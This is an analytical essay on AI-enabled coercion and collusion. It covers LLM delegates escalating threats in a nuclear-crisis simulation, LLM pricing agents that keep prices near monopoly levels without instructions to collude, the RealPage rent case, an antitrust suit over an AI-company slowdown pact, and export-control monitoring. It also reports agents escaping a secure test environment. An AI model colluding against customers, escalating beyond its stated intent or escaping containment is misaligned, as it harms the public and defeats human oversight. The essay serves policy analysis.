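GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, even though it had the stronger nuclear force, because its opponents learned that it would not use that force. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. It won eight of its twelve games against the other models.

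The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a model had reason to escalate even if it expected its opponent never to yield. Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but one side's gain was the other's loss, so a concession could not lead to a better deal for both. There was also no surplus to share, so the simulation can't show whether AI threats would win a larger share of one. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings and that newer models may behave differently. Still, the games give a reason to doubt that AI delegates will yield as readily as B does in Nash's model. If B gave in only a quarter of the time, A's price war would earn it less than making no threat at all.

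### How targets can resist

The most direct defence is to become known for refusing. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe "unbending" strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against which an extortioner earns more by being fair. Against one of these, a generous program from the student experiments, an extortioner who demands three times the target's gain averages 2.5 points a round, while one who settles for equal gains gets 3. By refusing, the target gets 1.5 points when it could have had 1.91 by giving in, but the extortioner loses three times as much. The defence depends on the extortioner learning that the target won't change. An AI delegate with fixed instructions to refuse could make that easier to believe.

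In the price war example, B can deter the threat without refusing every time. Suppose its delegate is known to reject the 30 at random two times in five. A then expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 15 = 48 from threatening, less than the 50 it would get by bargaining normally. If A threatens anyway, B expects 8, which is better than certain war but well below the 30 it would get by always giving in.

A target can also refuse to receive threats. A threat has no effect on someone who never hears it, as long as whoever makes it knows this in advance. B's delegate could delete threatening messages unread and announce publicly that it does so. A related approach is to make yielding impossible. In 1991, Italy passed a law to freeze the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they could not pay a ransom. But a filter might delete an honest warning, and A could still start a small price war to get B's attention.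 The Italian law left families unable to save someone if kidnappers ignored the law.

Targets can also insure each other. If B refuses and A starts the war, B ends up with −25, so a payment of 55 would leave it as well off as if it had accepted A's terms. Ten other firms could cover that with 5.5 each. If A expects B to refuse, A has no reason to threaten, and the fund never pays out. The insurance must cover the losses from refusing, because a policy that reimburses ransoms only makes it easier to give in. It also fails if A can threaten all eleven firms at once, because the firms funding the payouts would then need payouts themselves. Automation would make that more likely by making threats easier to make.

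An extortioner also has more trouble enforcing a fixed, unfair ratio as the number of players grows, according to *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*. Since the end of 2023, the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument has let it respond jointly, with tariffs and other restrictions, when an outside country uses trade pressure against a member. But a group that can retaliate together can also make demands together, so a defence against coercion may become a means of partial coordination.

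### When both sides commit

All of these defences become dangerous if the other side has already committed. Suppose A's software will start a price war unless A gets 70, and B's delegate will refuse anything under 50. Neither can back down, so the firms end up with 15 and −25. Together they lose 10 instead of earning 100.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that more intelligence would not necessarily prevent this. Two highly capable systems may follow different but reasonable ideas of what is fair, with one aiming for the largest total, for instance, and the other for equal shares. One might also believe that its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff. They could try to agree on a rule for settling such disputes, but every rule favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. People also differ over what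 is fair. In a game where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it, average offers were usually between 42 and 48% among Western students, but ranged from 25 to 57% across 15 small-scale societies.

The people who choose AI delegates may make coercion more likely. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, several groups had to contribute to a common target to avoid a loss. Voters preferred representatives who gave less and pressed the other groups to make up the difference. Each group has reason to want a tough representative, but if every group chooses one, they may miss the target. Companies that choose AI delegates the same way could end up with delegates that can't reach a deal.

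In Payne's simulation, the content of each side's commitments seems to have mattered more than their credibility, though the evidence comes only from single games. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other's threats highly credible, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides found each other just as credible but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

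Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI developers should agree on compatible bargaining behaviour before they build their systems, while they still don't know whom a particular rule would favour. But in its own simple model of two developers, agreement is close to certain only when one is clearly ahead. The other then does best by adapting to whatever the leader has chosen, so the two avoid conflict on the leader's terms.

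## Does cheap monitoring make cartels easier to hold together?

A group can also use threats to control its own members. A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Each member could earn even more by secretly undercutting the others, so the cartel has to threaten to punish members who cheat. Customers, who are outside the group, pay the higher prices.

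In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that the hard part of holding a cartel together is catching members who secretly cut their prices. Once the other members learn of a secret discount, they match it, and it stops winning customers. If they learn of it only slowly, the cartel has to keep its price close to the competitive level so that members have little to gain by cheating.

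Stigler also calculated how the chance of detecting a secret discount rises with the number of customers who get it. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one price cut, a seller who gives the discount to 10 customers has about a 10% chance of being caught. With 100 customers, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cartels should therefore find it easier to keep prices up when they sell to many small buyers than when they sell to a few large ones. Stigler also predicted that cartels would work well when selling to governments, which open sealed bids in public and so show every member what the others charged.

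Now suppose software that tracks rivals' websites, stock and deliveries raises the chance of hearing about each discount from 1% to 10%. A seller who gives the discount to only 10 customers then has a 65% chance of being caught. Large buyers would lose much of their advantage over small ones.

### How patient do the members have to be?

Suppose each cartel member earns 10 a quarter while everyone keeps to the agreed price. A member who cheats earns 18 a quarter until the others find out. From then on, they all compete permanently and earn 4 a quarter. Let δ be the amount a member would accept today in place of 1 next quarter, so a patient member has a δ close to 1.

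If the others take T quarters to find out, the cheat gains 8 a quarter for T quarters and then loses 6 in every later quarter. In today's money, the gain is 8(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) and the loss is 6δ^T/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires δ^T ≥ 8/14, or δ ≥ (8/14)^(1/T). The minimum δ is about 0.87 if cheating stays hidden for a year, 0.76 for six months and 0.57 for one quarter. Faster detection therefore lets less patient members collude. The same reasoning applies to a bloc of states whose members agree to withhold a supply.

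Few companies are so impatient that they value next quarter's profit at only 0.87 times the same profit now. At an interest rate of 4% a year, the figure would be about 0.99. But δ also depends on how likely the market is to survive until next quarter. If there is a 15% chance each quarter that a new product wipes the market out, δ falls to 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.84. Members would then cheat if they could hide it for a year, but not if the others would find out within six months. Cheap monitoring could therefore make the most difference in fast-changing markets, where members have the least reason to protect future profits.

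This calculation assumes that members can tell cheating from bad luck. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Green and Porter modelled firms that can't. The firms see only the market price, which drops when one of them produces too much but also when demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time before colluding again. Nobody in the model ever cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is low, so a price war is poor evidence that a cartel has failed. The firms fight these price wars even though they all know nobody has cheated, because cheating would become safe if they ignored low prices.

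Suppose weak demand sets off a price war after every ten quarters of collusion, and each war lasts five quarters. If members earn 10 a quarter while colluding and 4 a quarter during a war, they average 8. An AI system that could reliably tell weak demand from cheating would make these wars unnecessary and raise the average to 10. Customers would lose the low prices they used to get a third of the time.

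Better forecasts can also weaken a cartel. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) cites a result by Miklós-Thal and Tucker that better predictions of demand make collusion possible in some markets but create new temptations to cheat in others. A member who expects an unusually busy quarter knows when undercutting will be most profitable.

### Petrol stations in Germany

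The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Germany makes fuel prices public, which helps drivers compare stations but also lets the stations monitor each other. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, such as more price changes a day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations. Stations that adopt early might also have better managers, so they used adoption across each station's brand to estimate the effect of the software itself.

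Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, summarise the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). Adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average, and the effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors than for those without. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted. The published version of the study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), reports no increase in such areas unless every station adopted. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained just as much.

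Stations in areas where every station had adopted the software also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with one of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Faster responses to price cuts shorten the time in which a cut can win customers, as a smaller T does in the example. In the 2020 version, margins started to rise only about a year after full adoption in an area, which suggests that the software gradually learned to avoid competing.

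The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2020 version put the average increase at 9%, and at 28% where a market had two stations and both adopted the software. The researchers had to infer who used the software, and they knew of no direct evidence that any brand or developer had acted anticompetitively. Prices can also rise without anything like a cartel. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models sellers who can change their prices faster than they can replace their software. In the model, a rival who cuts its price knows that the software will respond before any manager can react, and at least one seller always ends up with at least close to a monopolist's profit.

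### Software that learns to keep prices high

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can collude without instructions to do so. Their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which price earns the most in the long run. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with several rounds of low prices. Critics replied that such programs need long, costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them.

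The result also depends on the market and the learning method. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended up near the competitive price.

Language models can set prices in a market without being trained on it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. In this market, competing firms would charge 1.47 each, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93.

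Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices typically ended above the competitive level with both. One set reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other only stressed profit again, and the firms using it earned close to what a monopolist would. A company could therefore get near-monopoly prices from instructions that look innocent.

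The agents also wrote plans for their next round. Of the 239 sentences in these plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the runs continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The prospect of punishment therefore helps to keep prices up, as it does in a human cartel. The study's main findings also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2.

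Collusion is easy in this market because there are only two firms and every price is visible after each round. Under these conditions, the formula above requires a δ of only about 0.4. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to test what happens when sellers are less alike or more numerous.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
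|---|---|
| Two patient agents with the same data | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result most relevant to monitoring is that the price increase shrank by about two thirds when one seller had less information about its rival's past prices. A seller that can't see those prices can't tell whether the rival cheated, so its threat to punish cheating means little. Differences in model size had little effect, and the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Companies with very different AI systems could therefore keep prices up together, provided each can see what the other charges.

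Hiding rivals' prices may not always bring prices down, though. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the raw record of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their plans only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. But the two groups also differed in how often they decided and in whether they chose one price or a set of prices with probabilities. Some agents that revised their plans every 50 rounds competed even though they could see their rivals' prices.

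*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot in which pairs of agents running a recent model, GPT-6-Luna, set prices in the market that Fish and colleagues had designed. The agents colluded in three of five runs. When both agents stayed for ten more rounds, those three markets were collusive in all 30 rounds. When a new agent replaced one of the two, the markets were collusive in only 9 of 30. This brought customers little benefit, because the new agents' opening prices were above the monopoly price. Collusion in these runs depended on the agents' shared history, which a company would disrupt by switching to a new agent without giving it the old one's notes.

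Companies may also refuse to leave pricing to software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Prices were higher at first when participants had this option, but they kept overriding the algorithm or undercutting its prices, and fewer of them used it as they gained experience. The experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion.

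These laboratory markets leave out a lot, including new competitors, regulators and customers who negotiate. The experiments show that current models can keep prices high without instructions to collude, but not how often this happens in shops or on websites. The petrol study found a similar pattern in a real market, which makes the laboratory results harder to dismiss. But petrol is an unusual product, with public prices that sellers can change several times a day.

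### RealPage and the shared adviser

Rivals don't need to watch each other if they all send their data to the same adviser. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings on one street, each with ten empty flats. Each would consider lowering its rents, partly because it fears that the other will do so first. If both send their rents and vacancies to the same pricing service, the service can advise both to wait, since neither has to cut as long as the other doesn't. The landlords never speak to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the adviser as the hub and the rivals as the spokes.

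The adviser can do most of what a cartel's meetings used to do. It calculates a price that suits the group and tells each member what to charge. It can also detect who ignores its advice. But landlords also have honest reasons to use such a service, because setting hundreds of rents is complicated and an outside specialist may do it better. If rents rise after landlords sign up, the landlords may have been charging too little before.

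RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. Tenants began suing the company and its customers in 2022. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued in August 2024 after a two-year investigation, alleging that RealPage helped landlords fix rents. *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage* (Williams, 2025) reports that the department also claimed RealPage pushed landlords to accept its recommendations automatically. The White House estimated that algorithmic pricing tools cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. RealPage has always denied breaking the law.

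RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025, with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. Confidential data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions or aligned prices between competing landlords, as National Mortgage Professional reported. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360.

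The landlords have settled too. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 homes, settled with the federal government and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers, including Greystar, will pay renters $359.9 million. The money will be divided partly according to estimated overcharges, which range from 2 to 13% depending on the local market, IBTimes UK reported. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. The renters' claims against RealPage continue.

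The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Some critics think it also does too little to prevent harm. One told Common Dreams that it gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy. That is an overstatement, because the settlement bars the software from using rivals' current confidential data, although models trained on older data can still shape its recommendations. If landlords could learn of each other's secret rent cuts only from year-old data, T in the example would be 4. But the restrictions apply to confidential data, and many landlords advertise their rents. The German petrol stations raised their margins with public prices.

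### What can still break a cartel

A cartel's high prices attract new sellers who aren't part of the agreement. Monitoring lets members see that a newcomer is undercutting them, but it doesn't stop the newcomer. They can invite it to join, but then they have to share the profits. In the earlier example, two members together earn 20 a quarter by colluding or 8 by competing. If a third firm joins, and these totals and the 18 earned by a cheat stay the same, each member gets 6.7 from colluding or 2.7 from competing. With cheating discovered after one quarter, the members now need a δ of 0.74 instead of 0.57. That is still below the 0.87 that two members needed when discovery took a year, so faster monitoring more than makes up for the extra member. With six members, the requirement rises to 0.88, which cancels that advantage. Cheap monitoring is therefore most useful to cartels in markets that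 few newcomers can enter.

Cartel members also have to worry about informers. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has offered conditional immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that confesses to a cartel. Software that tracks prices won't reveal which member is talking to a prosecutor. But the offer is of little use when companies never made an agreement, as when each bought pricing software separately and the programs learned to avoid competing. Clark and Ershov point out that a company that adopts such software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries.

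Authorities can use similar tools to look for suspicious prices. *Detecting Cartels* argues that economic analysis is unlikely to prove a case by itself but can help investigators decide which industries to examine. It also considers how cartels might learn to beat such tests. More directly, investigators could put a company's pricing software into a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see how the software responds, as Clark and Ershov suggest. They could repeat this test thousands of times, which is impossible with a meeting between sales managers. But a company in a competitive market would also match a price cut, so investigators would have to look at what happens afterwards, including whether prices return to a high level.

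Authorities could also require companies to tell their agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to such instructions. But Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially with a few harmless-looking phrases, and Bichler and colleagues did so by changing what their agents saw and how often they made decisions. So inspectors would need to test the whole system in use as well as read its instructions.

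A cartel can get its members' data more easily than an authority can, because members can choose to share their records, while an authority usually needs legal grounds to demand them. This matters most where companies negotiate prices in private and pricing software has nothing to track. Stigler mentions cartels that inspected their members' accounts, though this gave them only limited assurance. The confidential AI auditor that Forethought proposes for honest partners would suit such a cartel. It could read every member's invoices, report only whether anyone had sold below the agreed price, and then delete the data. Prosecutors who later searched the members' offices might find no shared price lists. They could still find the contract with the auditor, which would be harder to explain than pricing software that each company had bought on its own.

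## Is an agreement among AI companies to slow down a safety measure or a cartel?

Cartels usually hide their agreements, but in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies discussed in public whether to slow the development of their products. Within a week, four of their customers had sued. AI was the tool that held the petrol stations' agreement together, but in this dispute it is the product being held back. Slowing down together could be partial coordination at the customers' expense, or it could protect everyone outside the industry from a danger the companies are creating.

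### From the July letter to the lawsuit

In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a letter acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked governments to support a global effort to slow down, according to the Financial Express.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access to their safety practices, that the leading companies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development, and that countries cooperate on the risks. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He acknowledged the legal problem and wrote that the US government would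 need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied within about an hour that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to take the first step, involving evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. This account of the replies comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, as reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Two days after these replies, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

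Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules.

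The plaintiffs say they will get less for the same price, whereas customers in most such cases complain that a price went up. Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot that competition would have made worth $30 a month to her by next spring. If the companies slow down and it is worth only $27, she loses $3 a month and could claim three times that, or $9. The plaintiffs concede that no such loss has yet appeared in the products.

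Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the AI subscribers' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. In November, a judge in the same district let customers sue three memory chip makers that had cut production at about the same time. She compared the companies to "hawks flying in formation" (The Vanguard USA, *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*). The chip buyers have to infer an agreement from what the companies did, while the AI subscribers can cite the executives' own words. But an executive can agree with an essay without promising to carry it out, and Altman publicly committed OpenAI to evaluators, not to a speed limit. The weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed.

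The court has not yet tested any of this. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but that ruling doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law. As of October, the court's calendar listed the first case conference for 23 December.

### Would good intentions help in court?

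A safety motive might not help the companies much. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the French technology site Clubic that competition economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the companies made their position harder to defend by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow from it.

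The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The *Buist* plaintiffs likewise argue that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

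David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. Under that doctrine, competitors may restrict themselves if the restriction is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. For example, two companies might test each other's models for the ability to help build weapons, and each might agree not to release a model until its two-week test is over, which makes the delay part of the testing. If they only agreed that nobody would release a stronger model before June, the delay would not serve a joint project. Lawrence's argument therefore fits Amodei's evaluators and safety standards better than it fits a general limit on pace.

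Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the same division, sees a risk in the safety work too. If companies agreed not to deploy certain safety measures, they could be accused of fixing quality, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen did something similar. They worked together on cleaning diesel exhaust, then agreed not to clean it better than the law required. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about a billion dollars in total, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had informed on the others. The Commission did not object to some of their technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

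The carmakers' deal did the most harm to outsiders who had to breathe the exhaust. If Amodei is right about the danger, an AI slowdown would instead make outsiders safer, though customers would give something up. But a shared safety standard could still harm outsiders as the carmakers' deal did if companies agreed, even tacitly, not to do more than it required.

### The request for an exemption

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, not just certain conversations.

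The request drew opposition from inside and outside the government. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and the request a pretext for building a cartel. Senator Josh Hawley said an exemption could let big technology companies stifle competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they proposed a structure for safety talks.

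The companies answer that they can't slow down much alone without losing ground to rivals who don't. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least enable them, and Altman says OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill based on a framework that covers only the largest developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a company is covered only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. That weakens the charge that the companies want rules to keep out competitors, because a start-up would be exempt while it was small.

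Officials have offered companies some reassurance, but not an exemption from antitrust law. In 2014, the antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing information about model flaws and misuse, but not for agreeing on release dates or the pace of development. The Justice Department is reportedly considering updated guidance, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any company with a concern. Guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Even so, most experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted guidance, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption.

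### Who pays, and who may join?

Suppose two AI companies share customers worth 100 a year, and each can spend 30 on a faster upgrade. If both upgrade, they split the customers and earn 20 each. If neither does, they earn 50 each. If only one upgrades, it wins most of the customers and earns 60, while the other earns 10. Neither will hold back alone, but both would sign a pact to hold back together, even if the upgrade were safe. The pressure that the July letter described also exists in ordinary competitive markets, so wanting a pact is not evidence of danger.

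How the companies use the savings is better evidence. If the pact required each company to spend the 30 on safeguards, each would still earn 20 and have no financial reason to sign. A company's decision to slow down without a pact is also evidence, because it costs the company money that a cartel would save. OpenAI paused training in September after its agents escaped a secure test environment for a second time, according to a headline in Fortune.

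Customers would still lose something, but perhaps not much compared with the danger. If 100 million subscribers each lost $3 a month for a year, the total would be $3.6 billion. Amodei feared damage in the hundreds of billions. At $300 billion, the slowdown would be worth its cost to subscribers if it cut the chance of such a disaster by 1.2 percentage points. This leaves out other losses, such as delayed medical discoveries. The two sides don't answer each other's arguments because the calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and the engineers' case suggests that a US court wouldn't do the calculation at all.

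A pact is also more suspicious if it protects the present ranking of companies. Limits based on how much computing power each company used last year would keep the leaders in front, whereas a rule that nobody may release a model until it passes a published test would treat newcomers like everyone else. China Daily complained of a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported. The complaint comes from state media in a rival country, but it has some force. Amodei wrote of wanting to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, which is hard to reconcile with a call for global cooperation. He could reply that a wider lead would give American companies more time for safety work, but Chinese developers would have little reason to join on those terms. Meta's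 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has not endorsed the plan either. If companies outside the pact keep racing, they will create the same danger later.

### What embedded evaluators could prove

Altman said OpenAI's evaluators would have access like that of employees. They could then compare a company's public claims with its test results, and check whether it ran the tests it had promised and held back any model that failed.

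But an evaluator who confirms that a company waited three months hasn't shown that the wait was necessary, since the delay would look the same if the company had waited to save money. The evaluator also hasn't shown that the model is now safe, because tests miss problems. And evaluators would know nothing about a company that refused to admit them.

The evaluators' independence depends on who hires them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, they would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. Even at a fixed fee, an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason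 to be lenient. The department could remove most of that reason by choosing the evaluators and collecting the fees.

If the same evaluators worked inside every company, they would know each one's training plans and release dates. Like RealPage among landlords, they could then coordinate rivals who never speak to each other. They would need a rule against passing one company's plans to another, and someone outside the industry would have to enforce it.

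AI could make an agreement to slow down much easier to police. Without it, a company might secretly train a stronger model for months. An AI auditor that read every member's computing records could flag an unexplained training run within hours, though a company might still hide a run on computers the auditor couldn't see. Faster detection makes cheating less worthwhile, as it does in a price cartel. The auditor would work equally well whether the agreement protected the public or the companies' profits.

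### Who could end the pact?

Outsiders can check when a pact to slow down should end if it lasts until evaluators confirm that a particular safeguard works. If it lasts until the members feel ready, a few executives decide how fast a technology reaches everyone else, and they don't have to answer to the people affected. This is close to domination even if the executives decide well.

The *Buist* plaintiffs are asking a court for an order that forbids joint limits on pace, computing power and release dates but lets each company take its own safety measures, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). Such an order would remove the risk of a cartel but bring back the pressure to race.

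Legislation could give public institutions the power to slow AI development. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would make developers of the most capable models report safety incidents and submit to independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Companies could argue their case before the judge, and voters could press Congress to change the threshold, which they can't do with a private pact. But this power would cover only emergencies, not the general pace of development, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

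Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (1 December 2026) that voters seemed to want action on AI, but that it was unclear what form it would take.

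## Can monitoring and control of supply bind states to a leading power?

An alliance's ban on sales to a rival country has the same problem as a pact among AI companies to slow down, which fails if one company keeps racing. Each member that complies loses sales, but every member gets the extra safety, including those that keep selling. The temptation to keep selling also grows as more members stop. If nine of the ten countries that make machine tools stop selling them to the rival, the tenth can charge it far more than the market price.

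A member of an alliance might gain 30 a year by letting its companies sell to the excluded country. If the leading power has a 10% chance of discovering the sales, punishes half the offences it discovers, and imposes a penalty that costs the member 200, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10, so the member allows the sales. If AI raises the chance of discovery to 60%, the expected penalty rises to 60 and the sales are no longer worthwhile. But if the leader punishes a close ally only one time in five, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.2 × 200 = 24, and the ally still allows the sales, although the leader usually discovers them.

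### Following 500 servers

Most signs that a shipment is being diverted already exist in the records of customs offices, ports, banks and company registers. Each holds only some of the signs, and the records are often in different languages and spell the same name differently.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders 500 AI servers. An AI system could read the export declaration, look up the buyer in a company register, and find that the buyer is four months old and shares a director with a company in Shenzhen. Payment records, if banks disclose them, show that a third company paid. The servers would draw about 5 megawatts, but the buyer's building has a grid connection for only one. Six weeks later, crates with about the same total weight as the servers leave a nearby port, declared as used office equipment. No single fact proves that the servers were smuggled, but together they justify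 an inspection. An investigator might need weeks to assemble these facts for one order, while software could check every shipment.

A system for detecting diverted shipments would raise many false alarms. If smugglers divert 100 out of 100,000 shipments, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 diverted shipments and 999 legitimate ones. Inspectors would then have about 1,100 shipments to search instead of 100,000, but a government that punished companies based on a flag alone would usually punish an innocent one.

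AI could also help a leading power punish an ally with less harm to itself. If the usual penalty would do the leader 40 units of harm, because the ally hosts its bases and buys its weapons, and the leak does only 25, the leader does better to complain in private. A system that searched trade and budget records might find a penalty that does the leader only 10 units of harm, such as delaying licences for one company the ally's government cares about. It could also draft a reward, such as faster licences for companies that open their books. The leader might then act on a leak it would otherwise have let drop. But the system couldn't make the leader willing to quarrel with an ally, or read records the ally refused to hand over.

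The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American controls on AI chips for the Commerce Department, seems far from having such a system. Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* (2022) reported that experts were already calling for AI in export control enforcement. In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks still complained of antiquated software and databases, according to his office's *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, averaging 62 days each. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* recommends that BIS try language models for one step, deciding which legal category a product belongs to.

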